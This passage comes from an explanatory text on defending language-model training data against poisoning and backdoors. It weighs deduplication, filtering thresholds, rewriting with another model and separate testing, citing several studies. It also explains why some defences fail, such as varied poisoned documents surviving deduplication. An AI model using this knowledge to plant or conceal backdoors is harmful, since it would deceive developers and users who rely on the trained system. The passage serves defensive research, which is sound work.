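Deduplication reduces verbatim memorisation because it removes copies of a passage. It should do much less against a backdoor. If the poisoned documents differ in everything except the rule, removing duplicates leaves nearly all of them, so the rule appears almost as often as before. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, removing duplicate documents did not change how much of the inserted text survived.

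Filtering can help if it brings the number of poisoned documents below the threshold. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would have to catch almost all of them, but for the simple gibberish backdoor, the share depends on how many there are to begin with. One hundred documents failed to implant that backdoor at every model size tested. To get down to that number, a filter would have to catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents, or 96% of 2,500. Because the threshold hardly grows with the corpus, a developer who collects ten times as much web text, and ten times as many poisoned documents with it, needs a better filter to stay equally safe.

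Rewriting the training text with another language model is a more selective defence. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the poison from attacks that relied on unnatural strings, but preserved about two thirds of the false claims in more natural text. The compression view would predict this, since a rewrite keeps a document's meaning and discards its exact wording.

Testing suspicious data separately is less reliable. Clarke and colleagues found that a model trained only on the poisoned examples could look almost normal, and that the backdoor appeared once similar clean data was added. A developer would have to test the actual training mixture, with the right trigger in the prompt. Hu and colleagues therefore also recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which does not require knowing the trigger.
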